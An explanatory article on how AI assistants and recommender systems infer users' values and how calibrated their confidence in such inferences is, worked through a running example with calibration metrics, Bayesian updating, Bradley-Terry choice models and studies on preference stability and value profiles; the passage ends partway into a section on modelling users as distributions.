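# Calibrated uncertainty when AI systems infer and report a user's values

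## What it means to infer a user's values and to be calibrated about them

Recommender systems, which choose films or posts for a feed, predict what someone will watch or click next. Chat assistants can draw on a user's earlier conversations when answering a new question. A user profile, or user model, is whatever such a system stores or computes about one user to predict that user's behavior or serve them. Many entries in a profile are plain facts or tastes, such as a home town or a liking for thrillers. Some are claims about what the person cares about, which are harder to check. A system has calibrated uncertainty about such claims when its stated confidence matches how often claims made with that confidence are right.

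Suppose a user, Maya, turned down a promotion in another city and visits her parents on Sundays. She has mentioned both facts to her chat assistant, which could infer from them that she puts family before career. Now she asks for help answering a recruiter. The assistant could open its reply with "You put family first", as though she had said so. It could also act on the inference without mentioning it, by drafting a polite refusal or leaving distant jobs off a list. Or it could say that she may want to stay near her parents, and explain that this is a shaky guess based on two things she mentioned, since she may have refused the job over the pay. Acting silently gives Maya the least chance to object, because she never sees the inference.

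### Values, preferences, beliefs and moral views

"Family before career" is a claim about Maya's values, which is easy to confuse with a claim about her beliefs or preferences. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), a study of how people judge a chatbot's account of what matters to them, treats a value as what a person considers important, a belief as what they consider true, and a preference as what they choose over something else. When Maya refused the new job, she showed a preference between two particular options. She may have refused because of a belief, such as that the new job would leave her no free weekends. A value, such as security, tradition or independence, is broader than either because a person treats it as important across many situations. If Maya values closeness to her family, that should show in her holidays and spending as well as in her choice of job.

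Moral views overlap with values but are not the same. The psychological overview *Values* (2015) counts both principles of right and wrong and personal priorities as values. Maya's Sunday visits to her parents are consistent with either. She may think that grown children ought to look after their parents, which is a judgment about everyone, or she may simply like having hers nearby and think no worse of a colleague who moves abroad.

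A stated value is one the user has expressed in her own words, as Maya would if she wrote "my family comes first". An inferred value is one the system attributes to her from other evidence. Users state their values less often than one might expect. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory dominates this field, holds that people are rarely conscious of their values when making everyday decisions. According to Schwartz (2022), they become aware of them when a choice sets one cherished value against another. The promotion may have presented Maya with such a choice, but most of what she types to an assistant will not involve one.

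Researchers need an independent measure of a person's values to check a system's guesses, and many use Schwartz's. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, sets out ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Benevolence means concern for the people one is in frequent contact with, and achievement means personal success by social standards. The theory arranges the values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones far apart. Achievement conflicts with benevolence because seeking one's own success can get in the way of helping others. People rank the values differently, and any one act usually involves several. Maya's visits could express benevolence, tradition or conformity (which includes honoring one's parents). Schwartz, Cieciuch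 and colleagues (2012) note in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* that the survey item "family security" measures mainly personal security but also benevolence.

Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire measures these priorities without using the word "values". Each item describes a person by what matters to them ("Being very successful is important to her"), and respondents rate how much that person is like them on a six-point scale. The current version has 57 items, three for each of 19 narrower values. Since some people call nearly everything important, researchers correct for each person's average answer. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) tested this version on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups and found it reliable for most values. Achievement, the "career" half of the question about Maya, was one of the less reliable values, with acceptably consistent answers across its three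 items in only 27 of the 49 groups. Respondents could also claim values they don't act on, though Schwartz cites studies that link people's scores to their occupations, purchases and votes. So a system that is "right" about someone's values in a study has usually matched their scores on a good but imperfect questionnaire.

### Measuring calibration

*Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the standard example of a weather forecaster. If the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 70% of them. The same test works for claims about people. Suppose an assistant estimates, for each of 100 users, the probability that the user ranks caring for close others above personal success. All 100 then fill in the questionnaire, and their answers determine whether the claim is true of each user. The numbers below are invented.

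| Forecast | Users with that forecast | Claim true for | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 20 points |
| 70% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 30% | 0 points |

The 30% forecasts are calibrated, but the 90% forecasts are badly overconfident. If Maya is among the 40 users in the top row, a calibrated forecast for her would have been 70%.

A reliability diagram plots the same information, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of true claims on the vertical axis. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Here the point for the 30% forecasts is on the diagonal, and the other two are below it.

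Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap, weighted by how many forecasts each group contains:

ECE = (40/100 × 0.20) + (40/100 × 0.05) + (20/100 × 0) = 0.10

Real systems produce forecasts such as 0.83 and 0.91 instead of three round figures, so researchers first sort them into bins. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) uses bins of equal width. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin, and warns that the result depends heavily on the choice of bins. One reason is that overconfident and underconfident forecasts can cancel out if they land in the same bin. The 2017 paper also defines a maximum calibration error for high-risk uses, which is the largest gap in any bin. In the table it is 0.20.

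The Brier score does not require grouping forecasts into bins. It is the average squared difference between each forecast and its outcome, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false. The average over the 100 users in the table is 0.234, and a perfect score is 0.

This score splits into two parts, which *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) describes as calibration and sharpness. In the example, the calibration part is the weighted average of the squared gaps, 0.017. The assistant could remove it by relabelling its 90% forecasts as 70% and its 70% forecasts as 65%. The other 0.217 shrinks only if the assistant gets better at distinguishing between users. Researchers already apply both ECE and the Brier score to predictions of individual users' preferences, as in *Uncertainty-Aware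 Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026).

Neither measure accounts for wording. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) points out that a model can be right on exactly 70% of the answers it assigns 70% confidence and still phrase every one of them as plain fact.

### Why population averages can be calibrated

A second assistant ignores its users altogether. The claim is true of 60 of the 100 people in the example, so this assistant gives everyone, including Maya, a forecast of 60%, and it is perfectly calibrated. A third assistant has learned something about individuals. It assigns 90% to 60 users, 54 of whom fit the claim, and 15% to the other 40, 6 of whom fit it.

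| Assistant | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| First: 90%, 70% or 30%, as above | 0.10 | 0.234 |
| Second: 60% for everyone | 0 | 0.240 |
| Third: 90% or 15% | 0 | 0.105 |

The second and third assistants have the same ECE but different Brier scores. The overconfident first assistant even has a slightly better Brier score than the second, whose forecasts contain no information about any particular user. *Calibeating* (2022) gives a starker example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster is right every day, and another always gives a 50% chance of rain. Both are calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25.

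It is tempting to assume that a user's values match the average person's, because that guess is often right. Across the 49 groups that Schwartz and Cieciuch compared, caring for people close to oneself had the highest typical score of the 19 values, well above achievement. If an assistant tells a stranger "you care a lot about the people close to you," the stranger will usually agree.

Something similar happens with digital twins, language models that receive one person's data and then answer questions as that person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 studies with twins built from each participant's answers to more than 500 questions. Accuracy was scored from 0 to 1 by how close a twin's answer came to the person's own. The twins averaged 0.748, while the same model reached 0.734 with no personal information and 0.746 with 14 demographic facts.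 Random answers scored 0.629. The personal data helped more with telling people apart, but the correlation between twins' and people's answers was still only about 0.20, compared with 0.08 without any data. These figures measure accuracy, not calibration, but they show that a nearly generic prediction can still score fairly high.

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, looked for the same weakness by asking models to fill in a personality questionnaire based on someone's Facebook posts. Having the posts did not consistently improve the answers, and the models often gave answers close to the middle for people with very high or very low scores. The test concerned personality traits, and its models, among them GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are old by the standards of late 2026. More relevant data may also help. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message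 Effectiveness* (2026), digital twins of 301 young adult smokers had access to each person's past ratings of messages. The twins' predictions spread out more than those of the comparison models, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the twins were picking up individual differences. Past ratings of messages are much closer to what was being predicted than Facebook posts are to a personality score.

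### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

A 60% forecast that Maya will put family first can stand for two different states of knowledge. In one, the assistant knows little about her and sees a 60% chance that she would always put family first and a 40% chance that she never would. One frank conversation could move the forecast close to 100% or to zero. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more evidence about the user would reduce. In the other, the assistant knows her well, and Maya herself wavers, siding with her family about six times in ten. More conversations would not change the forecast, because this is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation in the user's own answers. The expected Brier penalty on her next answer is 0.24 in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. The difference matters to the assistant because asking Maya a question is worth her time only if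 her answer could change the forecast.

Real cases involve both kinds of uncertainty, and the aleatoric share is not small. Peng and colleagues describe an earlier study in which digital twins reached 72% accuracy, which was 88% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers on a second occasion. This implies that people matched their earlier answers about 82% of the time. Some of the inconsistency may be due to careless clicking or a real change of mind, but even an excellent profile would miss some answers.

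The benchmark in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) focuses on epistemic uncertainty. Its labels mark whether a preference is established, uncertain or revised at each point, and therefore whether the assistant may act on it or should hedge or ask for confirmation.

### Another meaning of "calibrated"

Recommender researchers use "calibrated" differently, to describe a list whose mix of genres matches the mix in the user's history. Steck, in *Calibrated Recommendations*, a 2018 paper from Netflix, gives the example of a user who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films. A calibrated list for that user would be about 70% romance and 30% action. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in a survey also called *Calibrated Recommendations*, explain how most systems produce such a list. An ordinary recommender first ranks the candidates, most often 100.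 A second step compares the list's genres with those in the user's history, then reorders the candidates for a closer match, giving up some predicted relevance.

This procedure doesn't require a probability that a claim about the user is true. A list can have a perfect 70/30 mix even if the system that made it is very overconfident about what the user will enjoy. The procedure also matches the list to past viewing, which may be out of date. From here on, "calibrated" refers to probabilities.

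### From evidence to correction

An inference about Maya passes through several steps, and errors can enter at any of them. The system uses her words and choices as evidence to form a claim for her profile, and it attaches a probability to that claim. It may then state the claim, with or without the uncertainty. It also has to decide whether to act on the claim, ask her about it, or leave it alone. If it stores the claim in memory, it can use it months later in a conversation about something else. The last step is correction, which depends on Maya being able to see what the system has recorded about her.

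## Why words and choices leave a person's values uncertain

An assistant never observes a user's values directly, so it has to infer them from what the user says and does. Several sets of values usually fit the same evidence, which creates epistemic uncertainty. People's own answers also change from one occasion to the next, which adds aleatoric uncertainty.

### Maya's refusal by Bayes' rule

Maya's assistant might consider three explanations for the promotion she turned down: she puts family before career, she disliked that city, or she didn't want to manage people. Suppose exactly one is true, and the assistant starts by giving them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, called priors. To update these with Bayes' rule, the assistant multiplies each prior by a likelihood, which is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if that explanation were true. It then divides each product by the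 sum of all three, so that the results, called the posterior, add up to 1.

Maya would have refused the job under any of the three explanations, so the refusal has the same likelihood under each, say 0.9. Multiplying the starting probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 by 0.9 gives 0.36, 0.27 and 0.27, and dividing these by their total of 0.9 gives the starting probabilities again. The refusal therefore doesn't change how probable each explanation is, even though it looks like the most telling fact about Maya.

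The Sunday visits are more useful. Assume that they are twice as likely if she puts family first.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of the visits | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family before career | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 57% |
| Disliked that city | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 21% |
| Didn't want to manage people | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 21% |

So both facts together justify only a 57% forecast, and even that depends on the invented likelihoods. If Maya's parents live nearby, she might well visit them whatever her reasons for refusing the job. Raising the two lower likelihoods from 0.4 to 0.6 to reflect this reduces the forecast to 47%.

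The assistant could also mistakenly count the same evidence repeatedly. If Maya mentions four Sunday visits and the assistant treats them as four independent clues, the forecast rises to 91%. But the visits are part of one habit, and someone who visited last Sunday for reasons unrelated to her career will probably visit next Sunday for the same reasons.

The result also depends on which explanations are considered, because Bayes' rule only divides probability among those. If Maya refused because of the pay, we can't discover that by comparing these three explanations. Her silence about pay doesn't show that she is indifferent to it.

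Evidence separates the explanations only when they predict different things. Suppose a local employer offers Maya a management job, and she accepts. If the likelihood of accepting is 0.7 under "family before career", 0.7 under dislike of the other city and 0.1 under "didn't want to manage people", the first explanation rises from 57% to 70% and the last falls to 4%. Dislike of the other city is still 26% likely, because it predicts the acceptance as well as "family before career" does. The assistant could also ask Maya about such a job instead of waiting for one to come up.

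### Learning from choices with the Bradley-Terry model

Systems that learn from thousands of choices need a general rule for how likely each choice is. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every option a score and makes the higher-scoring option the more probable choice:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring option's probability to 73%, and a lead of 2 points raises it to 88%. In the common linear version, an option's score is a weighted sum of its features, such as pay or distance from home, and the weights represent what the person cares about. Developers also use the model to train chat assistants on people's comparisons of two replies.

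A choice leaves a person's values uncertain when the options differ in many ways at once. Suppose a system starts with a weight of zero on every job feature and adjusts the weights once, after Maya keeps her old job. The standard adjustment changes each weight in proportion to the difference between the two jobs on that feature. The invented example below uses a step size of 1, and a feature value of 1 means that the job has that feature.

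| Feature | Job she kept | Job she refused | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near her parents | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| In the other city | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Involves managing people | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Higher pay | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Office above the tenth floor | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

After one refusal, the model has given equal weight to every difference between the two jobs, so the weights now imply that Maya dislikes higher pay and tall buildings as much as she likes living near her parents. With the old job leading by 2.5 points, the model gives a 92% chance that she will make the same choice again, even though it contains almost no information about why.

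Further choices help if the features vary separately. If every distant job Maya hears about also involves managing people, we can't separate the weight she gives to distance from the weight she gives to managing, however many such jobs she refuses.

People rarely make this mistake about each other. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People would guess that the student wanted small classes or a liberal arts education, not a university that comes earlier in the alphabet. A standard Bradley-Terry model lacks the background knowledge to favor the likelier reason. The paper's system represented each option as 4,096 numbers, so two options could differ in thousands of ways.

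Their remedy uses background knowledge from a language model, which lists reasons for choosing each option and then condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films. The system then learns each person's weights on those dimensions alone. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, this predicted new choices better than learning on random dimensions did. The method makes sensible explanations easier to find, but it can't determine which of them is true of a particular person. Staying near family and avoiding management would both remain plausible reasons for Maya's refusal.

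### The inversion problem

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that people tend to choose what they prefer. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) questions that assumption with an imaginary "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner loves Doritos but has little self-control around them, so she used to buy only small bags. The pantry detects that the bags empty quickly and orders larger ones. Its predictions are excellent, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than she wants to.

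An inversion problem arises whenever a system needs to know a mental state but has data only on behavior. The paper compares this to sonar. A submarine's crew can turn the time a sound takes to return into a distance only because physics describes how sound travels through water. Inferring preferences from behavior likewise requires an account of how preferences produce behavior, including the role of habits, impulses and fatigue. More behavioral data alone would improve the pantry's predictions of what its owner will snack on, but would not show whether the owner is glad to have eaten those snacks.

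Kleinberg et al. describe an audit of Facebook in which the feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than posts by friends of the user's own race, even after the auditors accounted for interest in the content. When asked directly, users said they valued both groups' posts about equally. The auditors did not find the same pattern in Facebook's suggestions of new friends, where people choose more deliberately. In a separate laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. The feed had probably learned from quick, automatic clicks. People may not admit to a bias in a survey, but that can't explain the difference between the feed and the friend suggestions.

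The contrast also suggests a partial remedy, which is to compare behaviors that involve different amounts of thought. Reading an article to the end or commenting on it usually takes more deliberation than clicking on it. If the two kinds of behavior suggest different preferences, the system has reason to doubt the clicks. A company can also survey a small sample of users about what they were glad to have seen, then use their answers to interpret everyone else's behavior. When neither method settles what motivates a user, the paper recommends considering several possible motives, in what it calls a "psychological uncertainty interval". The pantry would keep ordering vegetables with confidence but treat the Doritos as either a favorite or a temptation.

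These remedies depend on deciding which of a person's selves to believe. Kleinberg et al. use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, and they concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean". Deliberation is a reasonable standard for choosing snacks, but it is less obviously right for Maya, who might convince herself on paper that she wants a promotion and then feel relieved when it falls through.

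### Why behavior alone cannot settle the matter

Perhaps a system could learn how a person's preferences lead to behavior by watching enough behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it can't do so without further assumptions. They describe a person by two hidden parts. The reward function, R, records how much the person wants each outcome. The planner, p, turns those wants into actions, and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. Together they produce the person's behavior, π:

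p(R) = π

An observer sees only the person's behavior, π. According to the theorem, for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the observed behavior whatever the person wants. The theorem holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation.

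Three accounts of Maya therefore fit everything she does. She may want to live near her parents and act sensibly to do so. She may want to get away from them and reliably do the opposite of what she wants. Or she may want nothing and follow fixed habits.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest account, as scientists do when several theories fit the data, doesn't help identify Maya's values. They measured an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the reward function and the planner turns the sensible Maya into the perverse one and adds very little to the program. This follows from the definitions, provided that the programming language is a reasonable one. The account in which Maya merely follows habits is among the simplest of all. They conjecture, with supporting examples, that a realistic account is probably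 longer, because it has to specify her particular biases and how strong each one is.

The usual reply, which the paper itself makes, is that we can infer a person's values by adding assumptions to what we observe. People constantly judge each other's motives and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as a mistake. The paper calls these "normative assumptions", because observation alone can't supply them. The Bradley-Terry model includes the assumption that people choose the option they prefer more often than not, which rules out the perverse Maya.

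That makes the theorem less alarming in practice, since nobody builds an assistant without assumptions. But the assumptions can be wrong in ways that the resulting probabilities don't show. The Bradley-Terry model treats mistakes as random, so they should cancel out over many choices. But a weakness for Doritos is systematic, so each bag a person eats adds support for the wrong conclusion about their values. The 57% forecast for Maya is also correct only if the assumed likelihoods are. Models that learn their likelihoods from data about other people have the same limitation, because those people's reasons may differ from hers.

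### Moral judgments that change within two weeks

So far, Maya's reasons have been fixed but hard for the assistant to identify. Real people also answer the same question differently on different days. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens by asking people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Each participant could take part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each. Six pairs came up in every session. The researchers switched the patients' positions on the screen and reordered their details to make repeated pairs harder to recognize.

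The larger of two studies recruited 82 people and analyzed the 52 who gave at least 300 answers. One of its harder cases compared two patients. The first would gain 10 years of life, had been waiting five years and had an elderly dependent. The second would gain 20 years and could work longer hours afterwards, but had been waiting only three years and was obese. The researchers defined stability as the share of a participant's answers that matched the participant's more common answer.

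| Repeated cases in the larger study | Agreement between participants | Average stability within a participant |
|---|---|---|
| Three easy cases | 99.2–99.7% | 99.0–99.6% |
| Three hard cases | 52.9–71.9% | 85.8–87.9% |

On the hard cases, participants departed from their own usual answer about 13% of the time, and only 5 of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six cases. Measuring stability this way somewhat overstates it, because a person's usual answer always makes up at least half of their answers. Someone who answered ten times by tossing a coin would match their usual answer about 62% of the time on average.

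The case above shows that a population can be divided even when its members usually give consistent answers. Participants as a group split 53 to 47, but the average participant gave the same answer 86% of the time. A forecaster who knew nothing about a participant would be right at most 53% of the time. One who knew each participant's usual answer would be right 86% of the time, and only the remaining 14% error rate is aleatoric.

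Close calls seem to explain the changes better than carelessness does. In the same case, participants took an average of 13.7 seconds over answers that went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds over the others. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant, and answers to the hard cases were less stable when the model gave the two patients similar scores. The formula predicts this, since a small lead means a probability near 50%. Some participants may have been indifferent, in which case choosing differently on different days would not be a change of view.

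The researchers also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. Part of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from fitting them to too little data. Each had at most 60 answers to learn from, and even an artificial participant who followed a fixed rule reached only 88.6% agreement across sessions. The models used to compare different people drew on all of a person's sessions, so the gap between the two percentages is not a reliable measure of how much more people resemble themselves than they resemble others.

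The participants were few, mostly American, and had no stake in the outcome. Maya's decision about her own career could be more stable than theirs because it matters to her, or less stable because it is harder.

### Noise and real change

A system should respond differently to different kinds of instability. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) separates response noise from preference noise. With response noise, a person's weights stay fixed but she sometimes picks the lower-scoring option, mostly when the scores are close. With preference noise, the weights vary. Maya, for example, might care more about her family on some days than on others. The paper's simulations also include lasting changes, in which a person starts to consider fewer factors, adds new ones or adopts different values.

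Lasting changes occur outside simulations too. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) repeated moral scenarios across sessions and found that some participants' preferences changed because they had started considering fewer factors. Averaging a person's answers works well for noise, but if she has changed her mind, the average describes a view she no longer holds. Two conflicting answers aren't enough to tell noise from a lasting change, but a longer series might be, since noisy answers go back and forth.

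People's judgments of an assistant's replies also change over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about people, participants chose between pairs of replies. Ten of them returned three days later and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one reply much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, but the pattern resembles the one for close calls in the kidney study.

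These figures imply a limit on how accurately a system can predict a person's answers. If someone gives her usual answer with probability p, independently each time, two of her answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)². A 68% match rate means p is 0.8. A system that always predicted her usual answer would then be right 80% of the time, and no system could do better without knowing what made her answers vary. If she answers some comparisons more consistently than others, the limit is slightly lower.

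### Film ratings and the magic barrier

Inconsistent ratings limit how accurately a recommender can predict them, a limit that researchers call the "magic barrier". Suppose Maya rates the same film on four evenings and gives it 3, 4, 4 and 5 stars. The best fixed prediction is her average, 4 stars, but it is still off by one star twice. Rating error is usually measured by the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Here it is √((1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4), or about 0.71 stars.

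In the general argument, each rating is the user's long-run average for that film plus random noise. A perfect recommender would predict every average exactly but could not predict the noise. Its RMSE would be the square root of the average variance of the noise, a floor called the magic barrier. A recommender that scores below it on a set of past ratings has probably fitted the noise in those ratings and is unlikely to do as well on new ones.

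*I Like It... I Like It Not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009) measured the noise by having people rate the same films more than once. The RMSE between a person's own ratings ranged from 0.557 to 0.8156 stars, depending on the comparison. Each figure compares two noisy ratings, so it is not the magic barrier itself. If both ratings are equally noisy and the person's taste hasn't changed, the barrier is the RMSE divided by √2, or about 0.39 stars for the lowest figure.

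If a user named Maya wavers between family and career, an assistant's forecast of which she will choose should stay away from 0% and 100%, however well it knows her.

The magic barrier is not fixed for each person, though, because some of what counts as noise has causes, such as mood, company or the film watched the night before. A system that could observe those causes could predict part of the variation, but it would have to collect much more information about its users.

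### Do people have preferences before anyone asks?

Treating ratings as a true average plus noise assumes that a true average exists. Many psychologists hold that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever the question brings to mind. The classic evidence comes from gambling experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic began publishing in the 1970s. Many participants chose a bet with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win, then put a higher price on the second bet, so their preference depended on whether they were choosing or pricing.

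Arbitrary details can have similar effects. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and another in which the order of questions changed how people assessed their own values. They also describe participants who revised their view of what was rational after hearing an argument for one side. Asking Maya directly about family and career would produce useful evidence, but the wording could influence her answer. "Would you move away from your parents?" brings different things to mind from "Would you give up a promotion?"

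*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies this idea to the ratings that developers use to train chat assistants. It examined cases in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, where the same person gave clearly different scores to identical replies. It classified 57% of these cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the content gave no plausible basis for a stable preference. One of these was an exchange of greetings. Another 32% were constructed preferences, where a person could reasonably judge the reply by more than one standard. Only one case, or 2%, looked like a genuine preference that had changed.

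Those percentages describe about 44 inconsistent cases, so they don't show that most ratings are meaningless. The classification also requires guessing from a reply's content why someone's score changed. Still, the distinction is useful for a profile. If Maya has no view on whether replies should start with a greeting, a system that records one has made it up. But she may really judge replies by their warmth at some times and their brevity at others, in which case the profile should record when she applies each standard.

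Critics think the constructive view generalizes too much from unfamiliar tasks. The economist Charles Plott proposed in the 1990s that people have stable preferences but discover them through practice and feedback, so their early answers would be erratic and later ones would settle down. The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson has argued that people also have inherent preferences, which can exist before they encounter the product that satisfies them. Participants' answers in the easy kidney cases were almost perfectly stable, which fits these objections better than it fits a strong claim that people make up every preference on the spot. But participants wavered on the hard cases, and may have constructed their preferences there.

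The dispute affects how a system should interpret inconsistent answers. If Maya is still discovering what she wants, her later and better-informed answers deserve more weight. If she constructs an answer each time, no single answer is the real one, and a forecast has to specify the circumstances in which she will choose. Each account may be right for some questions. Her scores on broad values are likely to be steadier than her answers to single dilemmas, because questionnaires such as Schwartz's combine several items for each value, which cancels out some of the noise. An assistant that has seen only one refusal and a few Sunday visits has little to average.

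## How systems attach probabilities to a profile

The 57% forecast that Maya puts family before career came from three hand-picked explanations and some invented likelihoods. A working system has to learn such numbers from data, most of it about other people. Researchers have built several kinds of system that do this, but most give probabilities for a person's next rating or choice, and few give one for a claim about the person's values.

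### Value profiles

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes a person with a short list of values in plain English and tests how well the list predicts that person's ratings. One language model, the encoder, reads some of the person's past ratings and writes the list. A second model, the decoder, reads the list along with a new item and gives a probability for each possible rating. The decoder does not receive the past ratings, so all its information about the person comes from the list.

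One test item was the question of whether choosing not to get a vaccine is moral. The decoder assigned a 94% probability to "immoral" when the profile put the collective good first, and a 92% probability to "moral" when the profile stressed individual liberty.

The best encoder was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the researchers used without further training. They trained only the decoder, a small model (Gemma 2 9B), on half of the raters and tested it on the other half. For each test rater, the encoder saw some of the ratings and the decoder predicted the rest.

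To measure how much a profile helps, the researchers take the probability that the decoder gave to the person's actual answer and compute its negative natural logarithm. A 50% probability scores 0.69 and a 90% probability scores 0.11, so lower is better. The average over all the test ratings is the loss. They compare it with the loss of a decoder trained without any information about the rater:

usable information = loss without information about the rater − loss with it

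On OpinionQA, a collection of US opinion surveys, the loss was 0.987 without information about the rater, 0.870 with a value profile, and 0.829 when the decoder saw up to 32 of the person's own ratings instead of a profile. The profile therefore provided 0.117 units of usable information and the ratings provided 0.158, so the profile preserved 74% of the usable information in the ratings. The typical probability on the person's real answer (the geometric mean) rose modestly, from 37% to 42% with the profile and 44% with the ratings.

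| Dataset | Usable information from demographics | From a value profile | From the rater's own ratings | Share preserved by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA (US opinions) | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 | 74% |
| Hate speech | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.079 | 76% |
| DICES (toxicity) | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 71% |
| ValuePrism (moral judgments) | none available | 0.286 | 0.305 | 94% |
| Habermas (UK opinions) | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 52% |
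| PRISM (chatbot replies) | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 220% |

Sorensen and colleagues claim more than 70% preservation only for the first four datasets. The last two have fewer than 10,000 ratings each, and the seemingly impossible 220% comes from dividing one tiny, noisy number by another. Each "rater" in ValuePrism is a single value, right or duty rather than a person, which makes it easier to summarize in a list of values. For people in large datasets, the share preserved was 71% to 76%.

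Demographic facts added almost nothing on hate speech and toxicity. They did better than the profiles on OpinionQA, but mainly because they included political ideology, which contributed 0.091 by itself, while sex, race and income each contributed 0.004 or less. Someone who reports being a conservative comes close to stating their values, so this result is weak evidence that values can be guessed from age or race.

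A poor profile can also be worse than none. On the toxicity data, the decoder's predictions were worse with profiles from two smaller encoders than with no information about the rater.

### What the calibration plots cover

The decoder's predictions were well calibrated, with points close to the diagonal of the reliability diagram. Decoders given demographics or past ratings instead of profiles were about as well calibrated, so the profiles did not cause the good calibration.

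Training on the dataset seems to have mattered more. Models without that training were less well calibrated. Among these, models tuned to follow instructions, as chat assistants are, usually predicted more accurately than raw models but often had a higher loss because their calibration was worse. An assistant that only reads Maya's stored profile and guesses what she would say may therefore be overconfident even if the profile is good.

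Calibrated ratings also don't make the profile's sentences calibrated. Suppose Maya's profile contains "you value liberty", and the decoder gives an 80% probability that she will oppose a ban on smoking outdoors. If 80% of such forecasts come true, they are calibrated, but that doesn't establish an 80% probability that Maya values liberty. The encoder attaches no probability to any line it writes, and its instructions include the line "it is okay to be speculative as long as you are exhaustive". Sorensen and colleagues did not ask raters whether the descriptions fitted them, and list doing so as future work. They also warn that several sets of values may fit the same ratings, in which case the encoder may pick one arbitrarily.

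Another of their experiments shows that different profiles can fit the same person's ratings. The researchers took 100 existing profiles and chose the eight that together best predicted everyone's ratings. They then assigned each test rater the one that best fitted the ratings already seen. On the toxicity data, these shared profiles preserved 93% of the usable information, compared with 71% for profiles written for each individual. On OpinionQA, the figures were 77% and 74%. The shared profiles had an advantage because the researchers selected them for their fit. Even so, a description written from a stranger's ratings could predict a person at least as well as one written from their own, so good predictions are weak evidence that a description is true.

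Sorensen and colleagues suggest using profiles to separate epistemic uncertainty, which a profile removes, from aleatoric uncertainty, which remains. On OpinionQA, the profile reduced uncertainty by 0.117 from 0.987, or about 12%. Some of the remaining 88% must also be epistemic, because adding demographic facts to the profile reduced the uncertainty further.

### Users as distributions

A chat assistant can also learn from a user's choices between pairs of replies without describing the user in words. One common approach is to train a small set of scoring functions, shared across all users, each of which rewards a different style of reply. A reply's score for a given user is a weighted sum of the scores from these functions, so the system only has to learn each user's weights.

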